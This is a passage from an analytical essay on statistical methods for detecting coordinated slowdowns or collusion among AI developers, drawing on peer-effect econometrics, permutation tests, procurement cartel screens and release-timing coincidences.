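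The group's average result is itself made up of its members' results. Averaging both sides over a large group, so that the noise cancels, gives

$$\bar y = \frac{\alpha + (\gamma+\delta)\,\bar x}{1-\beta}$$

and putting this back into the first equation gives

$$y_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + \gamma\,x_i + \frac{\beta\gamma+\delta}{1-\beta}\,\bar x + \varepsilon_i$$

The data provide two slopes, one for the developer's own computing power and one for the group's, but the model has three unknown effects. In a constructed example, both slopes are 1. At least three explanations fit equally well:

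- Developers respond to one another's results (β = 0.5, δ = 0).
- They benefit from one another's computing power but ignore the results (β = 0, δ = 1).
- They have no influence on one another. Countries with more computing power also have better universities, which raise every local developer's growth by 1 point for each unit of $\bar x$.

If one developer stops training but keeps running and publishing experiments on its chips, its rivals should slow down only under the first explanation. Data from ordinary years can't show which explanation is right.

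If an analyst also has to guess which developers belong to which group, a model of group influence can fit the data whatever the truth is, as Manski (1991) shows in a working paper of the same title. Suppose someone sorts four developers alphabetically into two groups. The first two grow by 10 and 14 points, an average of 12, and the other two by 15 and 21, an average of 18. A regression of each developer's growth on its group's average has a slope of exactly 1, which looks like perfect mutual influence. Any other sorting gives the same slope as long as the group averages differ. Manski concludes that behaviour alone is too weak as evidence, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. For developers, such accounts would include internal messages and testimony.

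### Gaps in the network

Classroom models assume that everyone in a group influences everyone else. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows that analysts can often identify peer effects if some of those links are missing and they know which ones.

Suppose developer A learns from B, and B learns from C, but A learns nothing from C directly. Suppose also that a late chip shipment puts C 4 points below its trend, and that B then falls 3 points below its trend and A falls 1.5. The shipment delay can affect A only through B's results, so β is A's loss divided by B's, or 0.5. C's poorer results then explain 0.5 × 4 = 2 points of B's loss. The remaining point comes directly from C's shortage of computing power, perhaps because C ran fewer of the experiments that it shares with B. The analyst couldn't make this calculation if A also learned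 from C.

For larger networks, Bramoullé and colleagues use a matrix *G*. If developer *i* learns from $n_i$ others, its row contains $1/n_i$ for each of them and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying *G* by itself follows the links for two steps. The analyst can separate β from δ if *G*² contains something new, meaning that it isn't a weighted sum of *G* and the identity matrix *I*, which links each developer only to itself. (The effects must also not cancel out, so βγ + δ must not be zero.) When five developers all watch one another equally,

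$$G^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac34 G$$

Two steps lead back to the starting developer a quarter of the time and otherwise to one of its direct rivals, so the second step reaches no additional developers. This is a fair description of public conduct among leading developers, since anyone can see a rival's prices and try its models. Missing links are more likely in private channels, such as staff moves or joint research.

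The requirement is stricter when members share an environment. Bramoullé and colleagues subtract a shock common to the whole network, and *G*³ must then also add information beyond the lower powers of *G*. This holds if some pair of members is three links apart. The method fails for a star, in which one member exchanges with all the others and they exchange only with it. It also becomes imprecise when nearly all members are connected to each other.

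The links must also be unrelated to hidden traits that affect the outcome. Bramoullé and colleagues found that American secondary-school pupils took part in more sports, arts and clubs when their friends did, but warned that the method would give wrong answers if popular pupils befriended one another and also joined more clubs. Engineers probably move most often between companies that work on similar problems, and those companies might advance together even if no engineer moved.

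Secret contact between developers also makes this comparison harder. *Social Networks with Unobserved Links*, by Lewbel, Qu and Tang, shows how to estimate influence without observing any links, but the method needs data on many small networks, such as classrooms, and there is only one AI industry.

### Shocks to some members, and differences in variance

In *Inside the 'Black Box' of Project Star*, Boozer and Cacciola argue that the most credible evidence of influence comes from a randomly assigned programme that reaches some groups, and some members within groups, more than others. They used Project STAR, an experiment with class sizes in Tennessee elementary schools. Because some classes had many pupils who had previously been in small classes and others had few, they could look for spillovers to classmates.

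A fire at one AI developer's data centre might come close to a randomly assigned shock. For the comparison to work, the shock must affect other developers only through the first developer's conduct, which is often doubtful. After a fire, customers would move to rivals, leaving those rivals with more revenue and less spare computing power. A court order against one company might make the others more cautious even if that company ignored it.

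Graham (2008), in *Identifying Social Interactions Through Conditional Variance Restrictions*, also used Project STAR, but compared variances. Small classes differ more in average ability than large ones, because a few strong or weak pupils affect the average more. If pupils influence one another, this amplifies the differences. Kuersteiner, Prucha and Zeng (2021), in *Efficient Peer Effects Estimators with Group Effects*, give the variance of the average outcome between groups of *m* members as

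$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^2}\left(\sigma_\alpha^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{m}\right)$$

Here λ is the influence of the other members' average outcome, $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance of the shared environment, such as the teacher, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of individual differences.

In a constructed example, λ is 0.5, the shared environment has a variance of 1 and individual differences have a variance of 8. The averages of two-member groups then have a variance of 20, and those of four-member groups a variance of 12. Taking the difference, which is 8, removes the effect of the shared environment, assuming it varies equally in both sizes of group. Chance differences in group membership alone would produce a difference of only 8/2 − 8/4 = 2. The actual difference is four times as large, so 1/(1 − λ)² is 4 and λ is 0.5. The analyst can infer the individual variance from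 differences within groups, using a second formula that also contains λ. Without any influence (λ = 0), the individual variance would have to be 32 to produce the same difference, and members of the same group would differ far more than they do.

Graham concluded that differences in classmate quality were an important source of variation in achievement. The approach suits developers badly because it assumes that members did not choose their groups. Random assignment supports that assumption for pupils, but companies choose their partners. The approach also needs many groups, since with ten of each size, the difference of 8 in the example would have a standard error of about 10.

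Rose (2017), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks using variance restrictions*, combines variances with networks by comparing how closely peers move together with how closely peers of peers do. In principle, a similar comparison could be made between pairs of developers.

### An exposure matrix and a contact matrix

The analyst starts with the residual correlation $r_{ij}$ for each pair of developers and records two further numbers. $E_{ij}$ measures how far the two depend on the same outside conditions, and $C_{ij}$ how much contact they have. The test is a regression across pairs:

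$$r_{ij} = \theta_0 + \theta_E\,E_{ij} + \theta_C\,C_{ij} + u_{ij}$$

If $\theta_C$ is positive, pairs with more contact move together more closely than other pairs with the same shared exposure.

In the model from the first section, the covariance that a driver creates between two developers equals the product of their exposures times the driver's variance, which would be the ideal entry in the exposure matrix. Outsiders rarely know this value, but they can estimate overlap. If A gets 70% of its chips from one supplier and 30% from another, while B's shares are 40% and 60%, the overlap is the sum of the smaller shares, 40% + 30% = 70%. The exposure matrix can also record shared cloud companies and jurisdictions. It should include shared evaluators, because one revision by an evaluator can change both developers' scores. The contact matrix records staff moves, membership of joint bodies and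 known agreements.

Some relationships could go in either matrix. Two developers that rent from the same cloud company suffer the same outages, but the company's salespeople may also tell each developer about the other's plans. The analyst should decide where to put these relationships before looking at the correlations, since moving one entry could change the result.

In a constructed example, developers A to D buy chips from one supplier and E to H from another. A, B, C and E belong to a forum where their managers meet. The 28 pairs have these average residual correlations:

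| | Both in the forum | Not both in the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Same supplier | 0.5 (3 pairs) | 0.4 (9 pairs) |
| Different suppliers | 0.2 (3 pairs) | 0.1 (13 pairs) |

Contact adds 0.1 in both rows, so $\theta_C$ is 0.1, and a shared supplier adds 0.3. If we ignored suppliers, we would estimate the effect of contact at 0.13, because forum pairs share a supplier slightly more often than other pairs. Subtracting the average of all developers beforehand would do less harm here than in the CD test. If the developers are about equally noisy, the subtraction lowers the correlations of unrelated pairs by similar amounts, which $\theta_0$ absorbs.

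Ordinary standard errors don't work for this regression, because pairs that share a developer aren't independent. *Sensitivity of MRQAP tests to collinearity and autocorrelation conditions* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, 2007) studies tests that solve this by permuting labels. The analyst leaves the correlations in place and shuffles the developers' names on the contact matrix, changing rows and columns together, so the forum might now consist of B, D, F and H. Repeating the regression for many shuffles shows how often a randomly chosen forum would have an effect at least as large as the real forum's.

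A simple shuffle also destroys the relation between contact and exposure. Dekker and colleagues therefore propose removing from the contact matrix whatever the exposure matrix predicts, then shuffling only the remainder. This method and an older one, which shuffles the part of the correlations that exposure doesn't explain, were the most reliable of the five they compared. All five became less reliable when very skewed data coincided with a strong spurious relation. Data on staff moves could easily have this problem, since most pairs of companies may exchange hardly anyone and a few may exchange dozens.

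Overlap between the matrices weakens the test. If companies in contact nearly always share suppliers too, few pairs can be used to estimate the effect of contact alone, and the standard error of that estimate grows. Overlap also causes bias when the exposure matrix contains errors. If contact is correlated with true exposure, the regression attributes some of the effect of exposure to contact. In the constructed table below, contact has no effect and 30% of the variance in measured exposure is error. The last column assumes that both variables are scaled so that their true values have a variance of 1.

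| Correlation between contact and true exposure | Standard error of the contact effect, compared with no overlap | False contact effect, as a share of the true exposure effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 times | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.16 times | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.52 times | 62% |

More data would reduce the standard error but not the false effect, which would eventually look highly significant. Ecologists have a related problem with the Mantel test, which uses permutation to compare two distance matrices. *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure* (2019) describes how spatial patterns in both matrices produce too many false positives, even in the version of the test meant to control for them.

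Exposure and contact overlap strongly among the companies that signed the accord with the US administration. All of them are American, so they share a legal system and export rules, and they compete for many of the same chips and engineers. A high correlation among their scores would therefore be weak evidence that the accord mattered. American developers that didn't sign would be a better comparison than Chinese ones, if enough of them have regular scores.

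### Insiders and outsiders before and after a date

If a suspected agreement has a known starting date, the analyst can compare how each group's growth changed after that date. The estimate is the insiders' change minus the outsiders' change, which cancels out any driver that affects both groups equally.

Suppose an agreement truly reduces the insiders' growth by 4 index points a year, from 15 to 11. The outsiders, who grew by 12 points a year before the agreement, may react in different ways (constructed figures):

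| What happens to the outsiders | Their growth afterwards | Estimated effect on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | −4 |
| They lose 2 points because they learn from insiders' models | 10 | −2 |
| They gain 1 point because they get chips and staff that insiders no longer want | 13 | −5 |

The estimate is the true effect minus the spillover to outsiders. An analyst who can't measure the spillover can still state a range for the true effect, as Manski recommends when data are inconclusive. If the estimate is −3 and the agreement changed the outsiders' growth by somewhere between −2 and +1, the true effect lies between −5 and −2.

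Unequal exposure can produce a negative estimate even when there is no agreement. A memory shortage that lowers insiders' growth by 3 points and outsiders' by 1 point gives an estimate of −2, the same as in the second row. It helps to check whether the gap in growth between the groups was stable before the date and whether it changed in earlier shortages. The date should come from a document or an announcement, because an analyst who picks it from the chart will tend to pick the quarter when insiders happened to do worst.

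Noise is also a serious obstacle. Suppose each score has temporary noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the analyst fits trends to five quarterly scores on each side of the date. A comparison of four insiders with four outsiders then has a standard error of 3.8 points, almost as large as the true effect of −4 points. Using two years of scores on each side reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, but gives the outsiders more time to react.

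### How much open-model developers depend on the leaders

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are natural candidates for the outsider group. Many of them are Chinese and seem unlikely to join an agreement among American companies. But some may train their models on the outputs of leading American ones, a practice called distillation, so a slowdown among the insiders could slow them too. If outsiders' growth falls by *d* times as much as insiders' growth, the comparison recovers only 1 − *d* of the true effect. At *d* = 0.75, an effect of −4 looks like −1. At *d* = 1, the comparison shows no effect, even though the agreement has slowed the whole industry.

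The evidence on the size of *d* is poor. *America First* argues that a slowdown in the United States alone might also slow China, because Chinese developers follow public American models. It says with confidence that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, borrowed something from American models. Its evidence is mainly social media posts, including a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to the model. The essay describes its argument as speculation and calls for measurements of what share of each non-American release depends on public American models.

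Borrowing in one model makes it likely that *d* is above zero for Moonshot, but doesn't show whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. *America First* also acknowledges that American developers have adopted important techniques from Chinese ones, so a slowdown that spread to the outsiders could later slow the insiders further.

Distillation also depends on what the insiders release. If they agree to delay releases but continue their research, the outsiders may slow down while the insiders' private models keep improving. If they stop training but still release finished models, the outsiders may not slow down for months. The comparison would then show an effect of −4 at first and −2 later, and an observer might think the insiders had started to break their agreement.

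Comparing outsiders with different degrees of dependence would help separate spillovers from common drivers. Suppose outsiders with a measured dependence *d* of 0.25 slowed by 2 points, and those with a *d* of 0.5 slowed by 3 points (constructed figures). Extending a straight line through these results gives a slowdown of 1 point for an outsider with no dependence. That 1 point would probably come from a common driver, and the rest of the outsiders' slowdown would be spillover. If the insiders slowed by 5 points and were equally exposed to the driver, the agreement would account for the other 4 points.

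### Counting the possible groups

With so few developers, a permutation test is safer than a standard error that relies on a large sample. There are 70 ways to choose 4 insiders from 8 developers. The analyst calculates the difference between insiders and outsiders for each choice and counts how many differences are at least as extreme as the observed one.

In a hypothetical example, the insiders' growth changes by −6, −5, −4 and −1 points, an average of −4, and the outsiders' by −2, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0. Only one other way to choose four insiders from the eight gives a more negative difference, which is to replace the insider at −1 with the outsider at −2. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. If all four insiders had slowed more than every outsider, it would have been 1/70, or 0.014, which is the lowest possible value for groups of this size, however large the slowdown.

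| Developers | Insiders | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

More quarters of data make the estimate of each developer's change more precise but don't increase the number of choices. An agreement that nearly everyone joins is hard to test because there are hardly any outsiders to compare with the members.

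The calculation assumes that, without an agreement, any four developers were equally likely to be the ones that slowed most. That is wrong if the insiders are the four largest buyers of memory chips and memory has become scarce. A p-value of 1/70 would then be good evidence that the insiders differ from the outsiders, but the difference could be their exposure to the shortage.

One remedy is to exchange labels only between developers with similar exposure. Suppose five of the eight developers are American and three are Chinese, and all four insiders are American. Shuffling labels only among the American companies leaves five possible assignments, one for each company that could be the outsider. The smallest possible p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.2, so even a complete halt by all four insiders would not be statistically significant.

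## Pairwise tests from cartel detection

Comparing insiders with outsiders requires some idea of who the insiders are. Competition authorities often don't know this, so they check every pair of firms for signs that the two are not acting independently. Most of the tests they use come from public procurement, where firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid usually wins. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) worked out what competition implies for such bids and how to test those implications with ordinary regressions.

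### Independence and exchangeability

In their model, each firm knows its own cost of doing the work but not its rivals' costs. All firms know the public facts that affect costs, such as each firm's distance from the site. If the firms compete, their bids satisfy two conditions:

- **Conditional independence:** after accounting for the public facts, one firm's bid contains no information about another's.
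- **Exchangeability:** only costs affect how firms bid, not who the firms are. Two firms that swapped their cost factors would also swap their patterns of bidding.

Both tests start from a regression of bids on measured costs. With distance as the only cost factor, it is

$$b_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_i\,d_{i,t} + \sum_{j\neq i}\eta_{ij}\,d_{j,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $b_{i,t}$ is firm *i*'s bid for contract *t*, $d_{i,t}$ is the firm's distance from the site, and $\eta_{ij}$ is how much its bid responds to rival *j*'s distance. The residual $e_{i,t}$ is the part of the bid that measured costs do not explain. Analysts usually divide bids by an engineer's cost estimate for the contract, so that large and small jobs are comparable, and add a measure of how busy each firm is.

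To test independence, the analyst takes two firms, finds all the auctions in which both of them bid, and calculates the correlation *r* between their residuals. Fisher's transformation then turns *r* into a number that is easier to test:

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation can't exceed 1, so its sampling distribution is lopsided when the true correlation is high. Fisher's z-transformation converts it to a value that is close to normally distributed, with a spread that depends almost entirely on *n*, the number of auctions in which both firms bid.

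In a constructed example, an engineer values a road contract at 100. The regression predicts bids of 104 from firm A and 101 from firm B, but they bid 107 and 105, so their residuals are +3 and +4. Over 20 auctions in which both firms bid, their residuals have a correlation of 0.5. The Fisher transform of this correlation, *z*, is 0.55 with a standard error of 1/√17 = 0.24, which puts it 2.3 standard errors from zero. Independent firms would produce a correlation this far from zero about 2% of the time.

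Cartels can cause such correlations because members that have agreed to lose often submit high "phantom" bids to make the auction look competitive. If several members inflate their bids together, their residuals rise together. The test also has to cover negative correlations, because an agreed winner may bid below what its costs predict while its partner bids above.

Exchangeability requires all firms to have the same slope $\beta_i$ and to respond in the same way to every rival's distance. For instance, a firm can bid a little higher when a strong rival is far from the site. If firm A bids higher when C is far away but ignores B's distance, A may already know that B won't compete. To compare two slopes, the analyst divides their difference by its standard error. With hypothetical slopes of 0.10 and 0.04 and a standard error of 0.02 for each, the difference is 0.06 and its standard error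 is 0.028, so the slopes differ by 2.1 standard errors. A joint version of the test compares the slopes for several cost measures at once.

Bajari and Ye tried the tests on seal coating, a cheap surface treatment that extends the life of a road. Their data covered 495 public contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998, with 98 bidders. Almost all the firms they tested passed. Two pairs failed at least one test, and both included the largest firm in the market. That firm's owner had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owner of one of the other two firms had received a fine for rigging bids with the largest firm.

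But Bajari and Ye did not conclude that these firms were colluding again. They asked two experienced owner-operators of seal-coating businesses what profit margins were plausible, then compared a model of competition with two models of collusion, one for each suspicious pair. The collusive models implied much higher margins than the experts expected, so the comparison gave competition a probability close to 1. The experts knew the industry well but also had a stake in it. Still, Bajari and Ye, who originated the tests, used them to decide where to look more closely.

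Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, later applied the tests to California highway contracts from 2002 to 2008. They selected 724 projects worth between $1 million and $20 million and studied 14 pairs of large bidders that had bid together at least 15 times. Their cost measures were distance, capacity, current workload relative to capacity, and the closest rival's distance. They rejected independence for every pair except bidders D and T, and rejected exchangeability for 12 of the 14 pairs.

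Chance alone would produce about 0.7 rejections in 14 tests at the 5% level, so it doesn't explain the result. However, there was no known cartel in these data. Aryal and Gabrielli wanted to know how much a collusion-proof auction would cost the state, and they treated the firms that failed the tests as a worst case. Collusion could explain why nearly every pair of frequent bidders failed, but so could shared costs that the regression left out.

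### Shared costs that nobody measured

Two paving companies may buy asphalt from the same plant. When the plant raises its price, both companies bid more than their distances and workloads predict, so their residuals rise together. An unmeasured input like this is a common driver. If it accounts for 30% of the variance of each firm's residual and the rest is independent, the residuals have a correlation of 0.3 without any coordination. The correlation is also 0.3 if the input accounts for 60% of one firm's variance and 15% of the other's, because √(0.6 × 0.15) = 0.3. The possibility of an unmeasured common driver is the main objection to the independence test. Data from more auctions would not resolve it, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of that correlation more precise.

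Better cost data can greatly reduce the residual correlation between bidders. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. The bidders saw six facts about each order, such as its size and urgency. The residual correlation between different models was 0.023 after controlling for only two of these facts, and 0.0001 after controlling for all six, with their squares and interactions.

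For pairs of bidders that ran on the same model, the better controls reduced the correlation from 0.110 to 0.053, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.030 to 0.078, still excluded zero. These bidders had no agreement and exchanged no messages. Their bids were linked because the same model was making both decisions. (The experiment tested models as bidders, so it isn't evidence about how the companies that made them behave.)

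Imperfect data on the unmeasured input remove only part of the correlation it causes. Suppose a new measure captures two-thirds of the variation in that input in the 30% example. The shared part of the variance falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the independent part remains 0.7, so the correlation falls to 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. In a large enough sample, a test would still reject independence.

Bajari and Ye also suggest giving each contract its own effect in the regression, which absorbs any cost that raises all bids for that contract equally. But this is equivalent to subtracting the average of all developers, and it also forces the residuals for each contract to sum to zero. If four independent firms bid for every contract, their residual correlations average −0.33. Aryal and Gabrielli included contract effects, and their auctions had slightly more than four bidders on average, so zero may have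 been the wrong benchmark for their independence test.

Other tests make weaker assumptions about how firms behave. Hespanhol (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, argues that tests based on exact equilibrium produce too many false positives because real firms make mistakes and the analyst's model is never quite right. Hespanhol's test instead allows competing firms to miss their best response by a random amount. The analyst estimates the size of these misses from prices, then checks whether they fit an assumed distribution, such as one in which larger misses are rarer. This avoids treating every miss as suspicious, but the analyst has to know what kind of distribution ordinary mistakes follow.

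Another approach is to look for bids that no competitive firm would make, whatever its costs. Xu and colleagues cite the screens of Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2022) as proof that observed bids alone can provide evidence of noncompetitive bidding. One sign is a gap just above the winning bids. For example, a firm might regularly win with bids of 100 when no losing bid is ever between 100 and 102. The firm could have bid just under 102, won the same contracts and earned almost 2 more on each. A competitive firm that knew roughly how its rivals bid would not keep giving up that money.

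A cartel would explain the gap, because the other members bid well above the agreed winner to make sure that it wins. An unmeasured rise in asphalt prices would not explain it, since the firm would still have gained by bidding higher. The screen is therefore robust to the main objection to residual correlations. But it requires a count of how often a slightly different bid would have won, which is available from auction data but not from capability scores.

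### A cartel that imitated competition

Bajari and Ye recognised that a clever cartel could pass both of their tests. If every firm in the market belongs to the cartel, each can calculate the bid it would have made under competition and multiply it by 1.1. All prices are 10% higher, but the residuals are still independent and bids still depend on costs in the same way for every firm. In 2003, they knew of no real cartel that had done this.

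*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) describes one that came close. From January 1999 to March 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino colluded on virtually every contract under a written agreement of thirteen articles. Their owners or managers met weekly to choose a winner for each contract. The criteria included each firm's workload and its distance from the site, so contracts tended to go to the firm that could do the work most cheaply. The other firms submitted higher bids. The agreement required justifiable cost calculations for these bids and forbade identical amounts. The members controlled most of the local asphalt supply and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

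Imhof and colleagues used data on 183 tenders from the cartel period to test whether costs determined the winners. They trained a combination of machine-learning methods to tell the lowest bid in a tender from the second-lowest. The predictions were right about 70% of the time when they used distance and workload, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when they used only measures of whose turn it was to win.

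They then ran the Bajari–Ye tests on the 103 pairs of bidders with at least five tenders in common. Every pair was colluding, so a perfect test would have flagged all of them.

| Result for 103 colluding pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Failed independence | 17 |
| Failed exchangeability | 34 |
| Failed both | 4 |
| Passed both | 56 |

The last two rows come from the paper's detailed results for each pair. (Its summary table appears to have swapped the number of pairs that failed one test with the number that failed neither.)

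Even the 17 rejections of independence are weaker evidence than they look. At the 5% level, about five of 103 independent pairs would fail the test by chance. Only two pairs remained after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. Sixteen of the 17 correlations were negative, as were about three-quarters of all 103. Independent bidders would also have had negative correlations on average, around −0.2, because the regression gave each tender its own effect and there were about six bids per tender. One pair with 70 common tenders had a correlation of −0.32, which is clearly different from zero but only about one standard error from −0.2.

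Imhof and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the cartel's imitation of competitive bidding. That probably explains much of it, but small samples must have contributed too. Around 40 of the 103 pairs had 15 or fewer tenders in common. The test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than half the time with 15 tenders, and only about 12% of the time with five.

The exchangeability test did not separate the two periods well either. It flagged 14 of 26 pairs (54%) after the cartel collapsed, when the firms were competing, compared with 33% while the cartel was active. The later period had only 40 tenders, so its rejections may well be false alarms.

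Prices were much more revealing. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were roughly 30 percentage points below the engineers' estimates, whereas the cartel's bids had matched or exceeded them. Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%. The engineers probably based their estimates on earlier bids, so the cartel's later bids were compared with its own high prices. A trend line fitted to AI developers' scores can hide long-standing restraint in the same way.

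### Links that only pairs of records reveal

The Ticino firms looked fairly normal when compared in pairs, but their prices were far too high. Xu and colleagues study the opposite case, in which every bidder looks competitive on its own and the only evidence is in how the bids move together. They prove that no test of a single bidder's record can detect the link, however large the sample.

In their auction, the highest bid wins and the seller receives it. Each bid is the sum of a part that public information explains and an unexplained part. In the simplest version of the construction, the unexplained part has a normal distribution and is

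$$\varepsilon_{i,t} = \sqrt{\rho}\,z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_{i,t}$$

All members of the group use the same random number $z_t$ in round *t*, while each bidder has its own $u_{i,t}$. Both have variance 1, so $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 however strong the link is. The members can each calculate $z_t$ from a secret key and public data, without sending a message during the auctions. A further transformation extends the result to distributions that are not normal.

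Because $z_t$ is drawn afresh in each round, bidder *i*'s unexplained parts are independent draws from the same distribution as under competition. A test that uses only this bidder's data therefore rejects equally often in both cases. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it will flag a perfectly linked bidder 5% of the time, the same as an honest one.

Comparing two bidders' records reveals the link, because their unexplained parts have a correlation of ρ. In simulations with eight bidders, two of them linked, the pairwise test detected the link every time when there were enough rounds. After correcting for all 28 pairs, the test had a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 with 200 rounds, or about 0.022 with 20,000 rounds.

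The link between bids can also be profitable. If two bids are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3. If the two bids are always identical, the higher bid averages 1/2, so the seller gets less even though each bidder's bids, viewed alone, look the same as before. With outside bidders, the seller's loss doesn't necessarily go to the group, but in the simulations the group gained whenever the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably.

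The theorem depends on two conditions. First, each bidder's own distribution of bids must be the same as under competition. A cartel that raises all its prices by 10% violates this, and a test of one firm's prices could detect the increase given a good benchmark. Second, the shared random number must be new in every round. If half of it carries over, successive bids by the same bidder have a correlation of 0.40, which a single-bidder test can detect.

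An agreement among AI developers to slow down would probably violate both conditions, because it would lower each developer's average growth and its slow quarters would come in a row. One developer's record could therefore show that something had changed, though not why. The theorem fits an agreement about timing better. In a hypothetical case, four developers each decide whether to release a model each quarter by, in effect, tossing a coin. If they secretly share one toss each quarter, each developer's release record still looks random on its own, but all four records are identical.

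Even a pairwise test requires an estimate of how strongly honest pairs are correlated. Xu and colleagues examined this in real auctions where companies called builders compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They had 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. Among pairs with at least 1,000 rounds in common, the top 5% had residual correlations above 0.91. Many builders turned out to be different identities of a single operator, which is legal. Removing the known cases lowered the 0.91 cutoff to 0.81, and also removing builders that submitted bids at nearly the same moment lowered it to 0.50.

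A screen that flags only 5% of presumably honest pairs would therefore need a correlation threshold of at least 0.50, and perhaps 0.81. Longer observation barely lowers the threshold. For the 55 pairs with the most rounds in common, going from 100 rounds to 3,000 reduced the correlation chance could explain from 0.15 to 0.03, but the 5% threshold only fell from 0.91 to 0.89. The range from 0.50 to 0.81 depends heavily on assuming that builders with similar timing share infrastructure. If some of them are real competitors, the lower figure is too low.

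### From bids to model development

To apply the independence test to AI developers, progress takes the place of bids, and computing power and staff take the place of costs:

$$x_{i,t} = a_i + \beta_i\,k_{i,t} + \gamma_i\,s_{i,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is developer *i*'s gain on a capability index in quarter *t*, $k_{i,t}$ is the growth of its computing power and $s_{i,t}$ is the growth of its research staff. In a constructed example, a developer gains 1 point a quarter when neither input grows, plus 0.5 points for each 10% increase in either one. If computing power grows by 40% and staff by 10%, the predicted gain is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 points. An actual gain of 2 points leaves a residual of −1.5, and the analyst would check whether other developers also fell short of their predicted gains that quarter.

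Unmeasured inputs are probably larger for AI developers than for road builders. Outsiders have only rough estimates of developers' computing power and know little about their training data or unpublished methods. If several developers buy training data from the same suppliers, and those data account for 30% of the variance in each developer's residuals and affect every developer equally, each pair of developers' residuals will have a correlation of 0.3 even without coordination.

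Exchangeability would require every developer to gain equally from the same increase in computing power and staff. A developer that uses its new chips to serve customers will gain less on a capability index than one that uses them for training, and a rejection of exchangeability would just reflect this ordinary business difference.

The number of observations is also a problem. For a true correlation of 0.5, Fisher's *z* is 0.55. With ten quarters, its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.38, so the expected result is only 1.45 standard errors from zero, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The chance of reaching that level, known as the test's power, is about 30%. To reach 80% power, the expected result has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, which takes

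$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.549}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 29$$

quarters, or more than seven years. The table extends the calculation to other correlations.

| True correlation | Power with 10 quarters | Power with 20 quarters | Quarters needed for 80% power, one pair | Quarters needed for 80% power, corrected for ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 25% | 85 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 62% | 29 | 47 |
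| 0.7 | 63% | 95% | 13 | 21 |

The last column applies when there is no particular suspect. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Five developers form ten pairs, so an analyst who reports only the most suspicious pair will often be reporting noise. Testing each pair at the 0.5% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, but with ten quarters of data it reduces the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 from about 31% to 9%.

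These calculations use a correlation of zero as the benchmark. If honest developers already have a correlation of 0.3 because of shared suppliers, the analyst has to distinguish 0.5 from 0.3. That takes about 140 quarters (35 years) of data for 80% power, even if the 0.3 is known exactly. Persistent residuals also increase the amount of data needed. If half of each developer's deviation carries over from one quarter to the next, the simple case needs about 46 quarters instead of 29.

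Auctions avoid many of these difficulties because they repeat the same kind of decision many times. The seal-coating data contained 495 contracts in less than five years, and the Ethereum auctions ran thousands of rounds in under a month. An engineer's estimate puts the contracts on a common scale, and officials record losing bids as well as winning ones. AI developers release only a handful of major models a year, with different purposes and training times, and can choose not to release a disappointing one. Monthly figures would add little, since public scores change only when a developer releases a model.

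A firm's distance from a building site is also fixed before the bidding starts, so an analyst can safely treat it as a cause of the bid. But developers choose how many chips to buy, so controlling for computing power can hide an agreement to limit it.

But the biggest difference is that the bids are sealed. A road builder can't see a rival's bid before submitting its own, so it can't react to that bid within the same auction. Independence is therefore a reasonable description of competition there. AI developers watch each other's launches and prices every day, and the most competitive among them may react fastest. Their residuals could be correlated because they compete hard, and an agreement to ignore one another's launches could reduce the correlation.

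## Timing tests: clustered releases and changes after an event

Quarterly scores can't show whether one developer responded to another's launch within hours or days, so an analyst has to compare launch dates. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called the models "dueling". But developers release so many models that some launches will coincide by chance.

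### How many coincidences chance produces

Suppose developers A and B release $n_A$ and $n_B$ models in a period of *T* days, on independent dates, with every day equally likely. Each release by A forms a pair with each release by B. The two dates in a pair are at most *w* days apart if B's date is one of the 2*w* + 1 days centred on A's. The expected number of near-coincidences is therefore about

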